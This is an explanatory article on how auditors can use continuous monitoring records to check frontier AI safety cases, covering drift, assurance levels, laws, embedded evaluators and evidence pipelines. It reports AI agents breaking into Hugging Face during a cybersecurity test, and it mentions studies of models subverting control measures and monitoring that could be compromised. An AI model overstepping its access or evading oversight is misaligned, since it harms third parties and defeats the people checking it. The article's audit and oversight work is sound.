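# Using Continuous Monitoring Evidence to Audit Frontier AI Safety Cases

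## Safety cases and the people who check them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from safety-critical fields such as nuclear power and rail, and developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the state of the art) have begun to adopt it. A developer writes a safety case to justify a decision, usually to release a model to the public, though it can also be to train a model or to let staff use one inside the company.

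An auditor's job is to find out whether the argument in a safety case holds. Auditors have traditionally done this by reading documents and interviewing staff, then writing a report. AI developers also run software that continuously records details such as which model version answered a request or which settings changed. An auditor can use these records to keep checking a safety case after the report comes out, and has good reason to because the systems change so often.

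### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a single statement that someone could support or refute. The evidence is whatever bears on it, and the argument explains why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim likely to be true. Here is an invented example, much shortened:

- Claim: members of the public cannot use the deployed model to write working attacks on industrial control software.
- Argument: a filter blocks requests for such attacks, and it misses so few that an attacker would lose the account before getting a usable answer.
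- Evidence: a test in which specialists sent the filter 2,000 disguised requests, plus the filter's logs since release.

Real safety cases nest many of these, so that a claim at one level helps support a broader claim above it. The argument is the part readers most easily skip. The test results in the example could be accurate and still fail to support the claim, for instance if the specialists wrote all their requests in English but attackers also use other languages.

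The example makes a safeguard claim, which is that measures around the model keep a dangerous ability from being used, though the model may well have that ability. An inability claim would be that the model could not write such an attack even with the filter switched off. To test an inability claim, an auditor needs a version of the model without its guardrails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any attempt to put an upper bound on a system's risks. The auditor also needs skill at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Continuous records bear mostly on safeguard claims, because safeguards run around the clock and produce records as they run.

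### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

In an evaluation, someone gives the model or its filter a set of tasks and scores the results. Continuous monitoring is the developer's ongoing, automated measurement of its systems and controls, such as a running count of requests the filter has blocked. Continuous auditing is an auditor's ongoing, largely automated testing of claims, and it may draw on the same records. For example, an auditor's script might fetch the filter's settings every night and compare them with those in the safety case.

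An audit is the whole engagement, which ends with an auditor stating a conclusion and taking responsibility for it. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They do not consider a company's internal audit team independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. They also use "continuous monitoring" to describe much of what auditors do. Distinguishing the developer's measurements from the auditor's tests is useful because a developer chooses what its monitors count, and an auditor who only reads the developer's dashboard has tested very little.

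A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, illustrates how monitoring evidence reaches outsiders. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. It gave the results only in summary, which readers without access to the evidence have to trust. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other collaborations, and METR tried to mark where that evidence had influenced its review.

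Evidence is machine-readable if it has a fixed format that software can check without a person interpreting prose. It is verifiable if someone other than its producer can check its origin, integrity or result. A record can have either property without the other. A log that the developer exports from its own database may be machine-readable, but the developer could have deleted a line first without the auditor being able to tell. A digitally signed letter from a testing laboratory is verifiable as to its origin, but somebody has to read it. Continuous auditing needs both properties because a fixed format lets a script check a million entries, and verification gives the auditor a reason to believe them. Even so, a valid signature proves only who signed, and the laboratory may have run a poor test.

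### Why a sound conclusion goes stale

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1, and a filter blocks anything above 0.5. At that threshold, the filter misses 2 of every 100 harmful test requests, and the safety case relies on this figure. Two weeks after release, the product team raises the threshold to 0.7 because of complaints that the filter blocks harmless requests. The filter now misses 10 of every 100 harmful test requests. The model hasn't changed, and the evaluation was accurate when it was done, but the safety case still relies on the miss rate for the old threshold.

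Configuration drift is a change that makes a deployed system differ from the one that someone assessed. It can come from almost any part of the system. A team may give the model a new tool, such as the ability to run code, so that a test of its written advice no longer covers what it can do for a user. The routing rules, which determine which of several models answers a request, may change so that some users at busy hours reach a cheaper model that no auditor has examined. Brundage and colleagues also list system prompts, memory, rate limits and the databases that a model consults as sources of drift. OpenAI similarly says in its guidance on outside evaluations that the setup around a model, which it calls the harness, can change how the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes, so performance depends on both the model and the harness.

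Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching validity conditions to a conclusion and withdrawing it when one of them fails. These conditions are facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold, such as which model version is in service.

They treat drift as one case of a broader mistake, the abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but wrongly takes it to represent the whole. An auditor may clear the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. Components that are each safe may be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public service well but protect the model's stored weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. Better records of the flagship product would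 not correct any of these errors.

An assessment can also come too late. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo does external evaluations for a living, so it has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

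### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The costs are their own loose estimates, and they gave the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
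| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off; a little internal documentation | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between paperwork and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
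| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision; extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

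The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1, the auditor leaves the company's statements largely unchecked and typically reaches a modest conclusion about one system, such as that three weeks of testing found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own evaluations and can confirm that the company followed its release gate, the set of stated conditions a model must meet before deployment. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively lying. Only AAL-4 entirely drops the assumption of good faith, and it is designed with arms-control treaties in mind as much as company audits.

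Continuous monitoring first plays a small role at AAL-2, where auditors check that the model and systems they examine are the ones in service. This rules out some configuration drift. Monitoring becomes central at AAL-3, where automated checks track model behaviour, deployments and computing use over several years, and a certification lapses when something material changes. But AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works as intended, and the table lists compromised monitoring among the things it cannot detect. Auditors who use continuous records rely less on what the company says, but they have to trust the equipment that makes the records.

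The levels are a proposal, and no standards body has adopted them as far as the published record shows. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers, so they know the work first-hand but would also gain if there were more of it.

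### Who audits now, and under what obligation

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors to review their safety practices each year, starting in 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes it as the first law in the country to mandate such audits. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The public will see redacted summaries. Under the interpretation in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*.

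An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complied with its own published safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model, so the audit covers the release decision. But if the framework asked for too little, a company could comply in full while a claim in its safety case was false. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the job, but that answer doesn't specify what standards they would use.

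In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. Signatories are exempt when a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, internal teams that verify them, third-party auditors and a board committee. It also notes that there is no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories accepted deadlines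 on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The White House wording has the auditor "monitor model safety", whereas Baker Botts describes an auditor who assesses whether the company's own monitoring works. An auditor who did both would be assessing its own monitoring.

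Most current outside scrutiny depends on promises from two companies. In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings,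 though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Newer partners get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce may read safety case documentation and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, may ask for redactions, and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally, although a board committee receives the unredacted report. Transluce calls its access "not comparable"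 to an employee's. The pilot's length would make it an AAL-1 engagement, though it includes access to some of the documents expected at AAL-2. METR has deeper access at Anthropic, but not the full access of AAL-3, because the architecture is off limits.

Critics think OpenAI has retreated from its pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Standards are indeed missing, but that does not explain why the company promised "employee-like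 access" in September and delivered something narrower in November.

Control over publication has been just as contentious. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

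Funding is also a concern. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the findings, but they doubt that this is enough, since an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. At AAL-3 and above, they would require funding from someone other than the audited company.

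Apollo Research provides the clearest example of what these evaluators will check. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, breaks the question into four claims: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Most of these claims concern what a model is inclined to do, so they fit neither the inability nor the safeguard type. The claim about internal use depends heavily on records from OpenAI's own systems. Apollo will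 have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it will also have to establish whether the monitors covered every place where staff used the models.

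## Turning a safety case into claims that records can test

No record could confirm or refute a safety-case claim such as "robust safeguards prevent misuse", so an auditor first breaks it into statements that records could show to be false. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tie each claim to a property of a particular object. "The classifier misses few harmful requests" does not meet this standard until someone specifies which classifier, what counts as harmful and how many misses are too many.

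Developers' published safety frameworks suggest that much of this work is still to be done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies. The best scored 75% for stating what its deployment safeguards must achieve at each level of risk. None scored above 25% for proof that the safeguards achieve it, and three scored zero. Nine scored zero for having a strong process for third-party verification of this. Developers may hold better evidence than they publish, but auditors should expect to write many of the testable claims themselves.

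### A hypothetical safety case with six claims

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A developer releases a model that handles 10 million sessions a month, or about 330,000 a day. A classifier scores each session for signs that the user wants help with a cyberattack. It blocks the worst requests and flags suspicious cases for staff to review. In its safety case, the developer concludes from six claims that members of the public cannot use the service to carry out serious cyberattacks.

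The table gives each claim an indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, to stand for the claim. A model's fingerprint is a short code computed from its weights, and the code changes if anyone alters them. The gateway is the entry point for requests from outside the company.

| Claim | Indicator | Data source | Threshold | Checking interval | Validity condition | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
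| 1. The assessed model is the one in service | Share of serving machines whose model fingerprint matches the assessed model's | Signed reports from the machines | 100% | Hourly and at each deployment | The reference fingerprint comes from the model that evaluators tested | Remove mismatched machines from service; suspend claim 5 |
| 2. The classifier runs on all external traffic | Share of external sessions with a classifier score | Gateway's session list, matched against the classifier's log | 100% | Hourly | The gateway's list covers every route by which outsiders reach the model | Close the unscreened route; search its past sessions for misuse |
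| 3. The classifier misses few harmful requests | Share of planted harmful requests that get through | Auditor's tests on the live service | At most 2% | Weekly and after any classifier change | Same classifier version and settings; tests still resemble current attacks | Restore the earlier settings or restrict access; retest |
| 4. Staff review flagged cases within 24 hours | Share of flagged cases with a reviewer's decision within 24 hours | Timestamps in the case-tracking system | At least 99% | Daily | Same rule for flagging cases; reviewers read the cases they close | Add reviewers; freeze flagged accounts until someone reviews them |
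| 5. Without safeguards, the model cannot complete a named attack task | **No adequate running indicator** | Periodic tests with the safeguards off | No success in an agreed number of attempts | Before release, after any change to the model or its tools, and every six months | Same model and tools; no better elicitation method has appeared | Withdraw the claim; reopen the release decision |
| 6. The developer followed its release gate | Share of gate conditions with evidence dated before release | Test results, approvals and deployment log | 100% | At each release | Nobody loosened the conditions after seeing the results | Report the breach to the board; pause the rollout |

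An indicator can be perfect while the claim behind it is false. If a partner company's access to the model bypasses the gateway, its sessions appear in neither the session list nor the classifier's log, and the match between the two remains 100%. A reviewer who closes every case unread would also score 100% on claim 4. The validity conditions cover gaps like these, so the auditor has to check those conditions separately.

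The threshold for claim 2 is 100% because of the volume of traffic. At 99.99%, about 1,000 sessions a month would go unscreened, and an attacker who found the gap could use it again. For claim 3, the auditor has to plant harmful requests, since a request that the classifier misses in ordinary traffic leaves no flag to count. A later section covers the statistics of how many planted requests are needed to support a figure such as 2%.

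The auditor also needs to read the indicators together. If the developer makes the classifier less sensitive, it flags fewer cases and reviewers keep up more easily. The figure for claim 4 then improves, even though the classifier lets more attacks through.

Claim 5 is the only inability claim in the set, and records of ordinary use reveal little about it because the safeguards are on. The intervals in its row therefore show how often a test is repeated, and no monitoring covers the claim between tests. If a test refutes it, the safety case depends entirely on claims 2 to 4, because the model could then do serious harm whenever the safeguards failed.

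The developer and auditor should agree on the last column before release, because a team whose popular product fails a check will be tempted to decide that the threshold was too strict. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes writing the response into the check. Each check consists of a metric, a comparison and a threshold, plus a setting that determines whether a failure is only logged, sends an alert or halts the process. The paper reports tests on two systems in the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Automatic halting is a good response before release, when a false alarm only causes a delay. On a live service, a false alarm would cut off paying customers, so developers will probably want a person to confirm the worst failures before anything is halted.

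### The ETSI procedure

In January 2026, ETSI, one of three official European standards organisations, published a detailed procedure for continuous auditing called *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, or CABCA). It covers AI systems in general. The AI Act doesn't require its use, though ETSI expects future European standards to require continuous assessment of some kind.

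In the first step, scoping, the developer gathers every requirement that applies to the system, from legislation to its own internal policies, into one document called the conformity specification. Where requirements conflict, law takes precedence over official European standards, which take precedence over industry practice and company policy. Much of a frontier safety case would come from the developer's own safety framework, which is at the bottom of this order.

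The developer then turns the requirements into measurements, a step that ETSI calls operationalization. Claim 2 would go through it as follows:

- Quality dimension: cybersecurity.
- Risk: an attacker finds a route to the model that the classifier doesn't cover.
- Requirement: the classifier scores every external session, with an hourly check.
- Metric: the share of external sessions with a score, which must be 100%.
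- Measurement: a script matches the gateway's session list against the classifier's log.

The developer must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, state how long it will keep the results, and identify known sources of measurement uncertainty, including any AI inside the measuring tool. It records all this in a machine-readable file that configures the automated checks.

Assessment cycles can then start on a schedule, after a system update or in response to an event such as a security anomaly, and every deployment of a new model triggers one. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports the result. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives a conformity status, and if they don't, the responsible party revokes or adjusts that status. The next cycle shows whether any repairs worked.

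The audit mode determines who that party is. In self-assessment, the developer reviews the report and records its own status. In third-party assessment, an outside auditor receives the report and the underlying evidence, possibly through an interface that lets its own software fetch new results, and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the evidence and can issue a "living certificate" that software renews or revokes as results arrive. The developer is then liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly.

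In all three modes the developer defines the scope and leads the operationalization, so it decides what to measure. An outside auditor must "verify or formally accept" those choices, and accepting them takes far less work. The specification also lets a developer accept a risk instead of reducing it, which removes the risk from the assessment. The developer in the example could accept the risk of misuse through a partner's service and still report full conformity. An auditor using the procedure should read the list of accepted risks before any results.

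The specification illustrates the method with two invented companies. One runs an assistant that summarises customer support tickets. A scan finds personal data in 0.3% of the assistant's outputs and logs, under the limit of 0.5%, so the system passes. The figure counts only what the scanner detects, so a scanner that missed more would have reported a lower one. The other company forecasts retail demand. An index of how far current sales data has moved from the training data reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the system becomes temporarily non-conformant and the report sets a deadline for corrective action.

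*Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a real-world pilot of the method's forerunner on two cloud services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. A tool collected evidence from both services through an audit interface, and a certifying body issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. The pilot showed that this process works for cloud security, but Knoblauch and Großmann concede that the forerunner still needed human assessment and gave up some aspects of quality to allow automation.

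*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to developers of general-purpose models and covers their duty to monitor capabilities. The chapter's abstract describes a process but mentions no trial on a frontier model. Knoblauch and Großmann both work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the institute played a key role in drafting the specification, and Großmann chairs the ETSI working group on AI. Most of this evidence for the method therefore comes from the people who designed it.

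None of these systems resembles a frontier model under attack. Claims 1, 2 and 4 are close to ordinary cloud security controls, since they concern which software is running, whether a control covers all traffic and whether staff respond in time, so the method should transfer to them fairly well. Claim 3 involves attackers who adapt to the classifier, and claim 5 concerns an ability that the developer hopes never to see used. Neither the pilot nor the two illustrations tests anything like these two claims.

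### Combining results into a conclusion

To judge from a list of passes and fails whether the safety case holds, the auditor needs rules for how the truth of one claim affects another. Zhao's AAAI-26 paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes such rules, called the Composable Assurance Framework.

The framework stores each result as an assertion with six fields: an identifier for the property, the metric, the value, the evidence, the context and a plain description. The evidence field includes a fingerprint of the exact model or dataset tested, so nobody can reuse the result for a later version unnoticed. The context field records the circumstances in which the result holds. For claim 3, these would be the classifier's version and settings, which are also two of the claim's validity conditions.

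Three kinds of rule then connect the assertions:

- Propagation rules carry a result through a change. If a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate and the developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate, a weighted average puts the new collection at 92%.
- Aggregation rules combine results from parallel components. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
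- Dependency rules make one claim conditional on another. A model's test score counts only if the records show that its training run finished properly.

Dependency rules suit safety cases best. In the example, the auditor could make the conclusion about public misuse depend on claims 2, 3 and 4, and suspend it automatically whenever one of them fails. Zhao also has the software recheck only the assertions that a change affects, which keeps the checks fast when a developer updates its system many times a day.

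Aggregation rules are riskier. Zhao offers the minimum of the component figures as one possible rule and allows for others. Suppose the classifier runs on 99% of sessions and catches 98% of the harmful requests it sees. The minimum is 98%, but if harmful requests are spread evenly across sessions, the service catches only about 97% of them (0.99 × 0.98). An attacker who knows the unscreened route gets every request through. An auditor therefore has to check that the chosen rule fits how the components work together.

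Zhao demonstrates the framework with a prototype and one case study, a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Automated fact-checking of 1,000 live answers shows that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy is to send an alert at 3% and restore the previous version above 4%, so the system rolls back. In a safety case, rolling back helps only if the case for the earlier version is still valid.

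The chatbot is closer to a frontier model than a demand forecaster is, but the property tested is much easier to monitor than cyber misuse. Fact-checkers can look up the right answer, and errors turn up regularly in ordinary use, whereas successful cyber misuse is rare and the people responsible try to hide it. Zhao calls the study a proof of concept and says the framework works best with quantifiable, certain evidence. For judgements that are hard to measure, the paper suggests a signed expert review that software cannot replace. Claim 5 could enter the framework this way, as a dated statement from the team that tested the model without safeguards.

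### How often to check

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each claim as often as the thing it describes changes. Governance, safety culture and the design of release gates change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. Events such as training runs, releases and incidents need a review when they happen. Configuration and user behaviour can change at any moment and need continuous automated checks. Claim 6 belongs to two of these groups, because an auditor can review the gate's design once a year but has to check at every release whether the developer followed it.

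The interval between checks should also depend on how much damage could occur between them, and Brundage and colleagues list impact on risk among the other considerations. If the classifier in the example stops running just after a check, about 14,000 sessions go unscreened before the next one when checks are hourly, about 330,000 when they are daily, and more than 2 million when they are weekly. These numbers justify an hourly check even on a classifier that fails once a year, although rates of change alone would not.

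*Governance-as-Code* (2026) applies the idea to systems built on generative AI and sets deadlines for retesting them. Its scheme monitors shifts in the model's outputs and changes to the documents the model draws on, its prompt templates and its adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour). A monthly probe checks for new capabilities. Minor signals trigger an automated retest within four hours, and more serious ones also trigger a human review within 48 hours. A new capability triggers a complete reassessment.

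As a result, the change with the gravest consequences takes the longest to detect. A capability that appears the day after a probe could go unnoticed for almost a month, or nearly 10 million sessions in the example. More frequent probes would shorten this delay, but they find only what they test for. It would be better to test whenever someone changes the model or gives it a new tool, since those changes appear in the deployment log immediately.

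### Certification that lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose applying validity conditions through "live certification". The certificate lists its conditions and is flagged or downgraded after a material change until someone has reviewed the change. Some industries already do something similar. Organisations with information security certificates have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must seek an amendment to their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements.

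Suppose the developer in the example installs a new version of the classifier. Claim 3 immediately stops meeting its validity condition. The auditor should mark it as suspended rather than false, because nobody has measured a higher miss rate and the new version may well be better. The conclusion about public misuse is suspended too. The auditor should also recheck claim 4, since the new version may flag more cases than the reviewers can handle. Claims 1 and 6 are unaffected. If the retest goes well, the certificate could be back in force within days.

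Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this for frontier AI, including on how large a change in capability should require recertification. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) counts any change to a fingerprint of the system's configuration as a substantial modification. This strict rule is unambiguous, but correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would suspend the certificate, and staff who see suspensions every day soon ignore them. Under a loose rule, the developer ends up judging its own changes.

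EU law offers a model for a compromise, though its rule covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The developer and auditor in the example could likewise agree in advance on a list of permitted changes, such as making the classifier stricter, provided that reviewers still meet the 24-hour limit. Any change not on the list would suspend the claims that depend on the changed component. Gradual change is harder to fit into such a list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not yet said whether drift that stays within known bounds but follows an unpredictable path counts as foreseen.

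Some claims should expire even if the developer changes nothing. Attackers share methods, so a classifier with the same settings may miss more requests in June than it did in January. *Conformance as a Distribution* faults the EU's rules for setting neither an expiry date nor a confidence level for findings of conformity, and proposes that every claim have both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticizes research on alignment safety cases for rarely treating a case as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. An expiry date would at least require the developer to revisit the case.

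### Why the first assessment still has to be thorough

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) comes close to arguing that auditors no longer need to carry out large one-off assessments if automated checks can issue and withdraw certificates. It argues that compliance should be a continuous signal drawn from a system in use, rather than a static verdict. A panel of language models scores the system's behaviour, and if their scores barely differ, the evaluation counts as reliable and no person has to intervene. When ETSI (2026) announced its specification, it likewise said that traditional point-in-time audits "are no longer sufficient".

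Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, accepts that a single audit becomes outdated but denies that monitoring can replace it. The monitoring system is itself software that reports on other software, and somebody has to establish that it works. Another automated check would need the same scrutiny. Eventually, an independent person has to examine the evidence on a particular day and make a judgement.

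Brown finds the same idea in ETSI's text. Stakeholders must approve the measurement plan before the cycle starts, and again after any significant change to the system or its requirements. The developer must already have the necessary expertise and monitoring equipment, which the cycle cannot provide. In third-party mode, the auditor must verify or accept the plan. ETSI therefore keeps the point-in-time assessment and applies part of it to the monitoring system.

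Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound. Models trained on similar data can share a blind spot, so the language models on the panel could all agree and be wrong. Only testing them on cases with known answers would reveal the error.

In the hypothetical case, the first assessment has to settle questions that the running indicators don't address. The auditor must trace every route to the model, confirm that the classifier's log records what happened, and judge whether a 2% miss rate is low enough. The auditor must also check whether the six claims, if true, would support the conclusion. For example, the claims don't cover theft of the model's weights. This omission doesn't undermine a conclusion about public use of the service, but it would undermine a broader claim that the model is safe.

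Brown expects such an engagement to take weeks, which is plausible for checking the monitoring behind claims 1, 2 and 4. Claim 5 needs far more time, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from the test without safeguards.

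## Collecting the evidence and testing the collection process

In the hypothetical case, the figure for claim 2 is the share of external sessions with a classifier score, and software that the developer runs produces it. The figure can stay at 100% when some traffic bypasses the gateway, so an auditor has to test the measuring software as well as the classifier.

### From event to signed report

For claim 2, a user's visit becomes evidence in five steps:

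- Event: A user opens a session. The gateway adds a numbered entry to its session list, and the classifier logs a score under the same number.
- Collector: A small program on each gateway server copies new entries to a separate store, and another program copies the classifier's log.
- Test: Once an hour, a script matches the numbers and calculates the share of sessions that have a score.
- Result: The script compares this share with the threshold and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.
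- Signed report: The software adds the details that a reader needs to interpret the result, then signs the report with a digital key so that an auditor can detect later changes.

The report for one hour might contain the following invented entries.

| Field | Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim 2: the classifier runs on all external traffic. Threshold: 100% | Links the number to a statement in the safety case |
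| System version | Model fingerprint; gateway 5.3; classifier 2.4 with settings file 118 | A result for an old classifier says little about a new one |
| Time window | 12 May, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC; the script ran at 15:10 | Exposes hours that no report covers |
| Population covered | 13,912 sessions from 12 of 12 gateway servers; excludes staff sessions inside the company | Exposes missing sources |
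| Test logic version | Matching script 1.8, with a fingerprint of its code | Lets the auditor rerun the same test |
| Result | 13,909 sessions with a score (99.98%): fail | Gives the counts behind the verdict |
| Exceptions | Three sessions, numbers attached; the gateway let them through while the classifier restarted at 14:37 | Lets the auditor investigate each case |
| Expiry | 16:15 UTC, or immediately if the gateway or classifier changes | Stops an old pass from standing in for a new one |

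Only three sessions went unscreened, but the exceptions entry shows a design flaw. The gateway admits users whenever the classifier is down, so an attacker who could overload the classifier might open the same gap on purpose. Exceptions should stay in the total, because the developer might otherwise excuse the restart and drop the three sessions, which would raise the result to 100%.

If one of the 12 gateway servers stopped reporting, the script would match the sessions from the other 11 and could still return 100%. The population entry would show the loss as "11 of 12".

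If no new report arrives by 16:15, the status should change to inconclusive. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes software with this rule built in. The software rejects evidence from a different model or configuration and returns "inconclusive" when required evidence is missing. A policy written in advance then determines whether to block the software change or allow it as a recorded exception.

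*EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain for certifying cloud services. Programs extract evidence from a service's infrastructure, code and documents, and the system assesses it against metrics and updates the certificate. One metric checks every five minutes that the service uses version 1.2 or later of an encryption protocol. The metrics aren't tied to a particular certification scheme, so the same evidence can be used for several. When the paper was written, only preliminary versions of the components existed, and they had not yet been validated in the four planned pilots. The paper is therefore more useful as a guide to design than as evidence that such a system catches failures.

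### OSCAL and its extension to AI

If every developer invented its own format, an auditor would need new software for each client. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a shared format for security assessment documents. In the example, an OSCAL catalog would list the available checks, a profile would select those that apply to this release, and a component definition would describe how the gateway and classifier implement them. An assessment plan would specify the tests, and an assessment results file would record the outcomes. A plan of action and milestones would track repairs, such as a change to what the gateway does during restarts.

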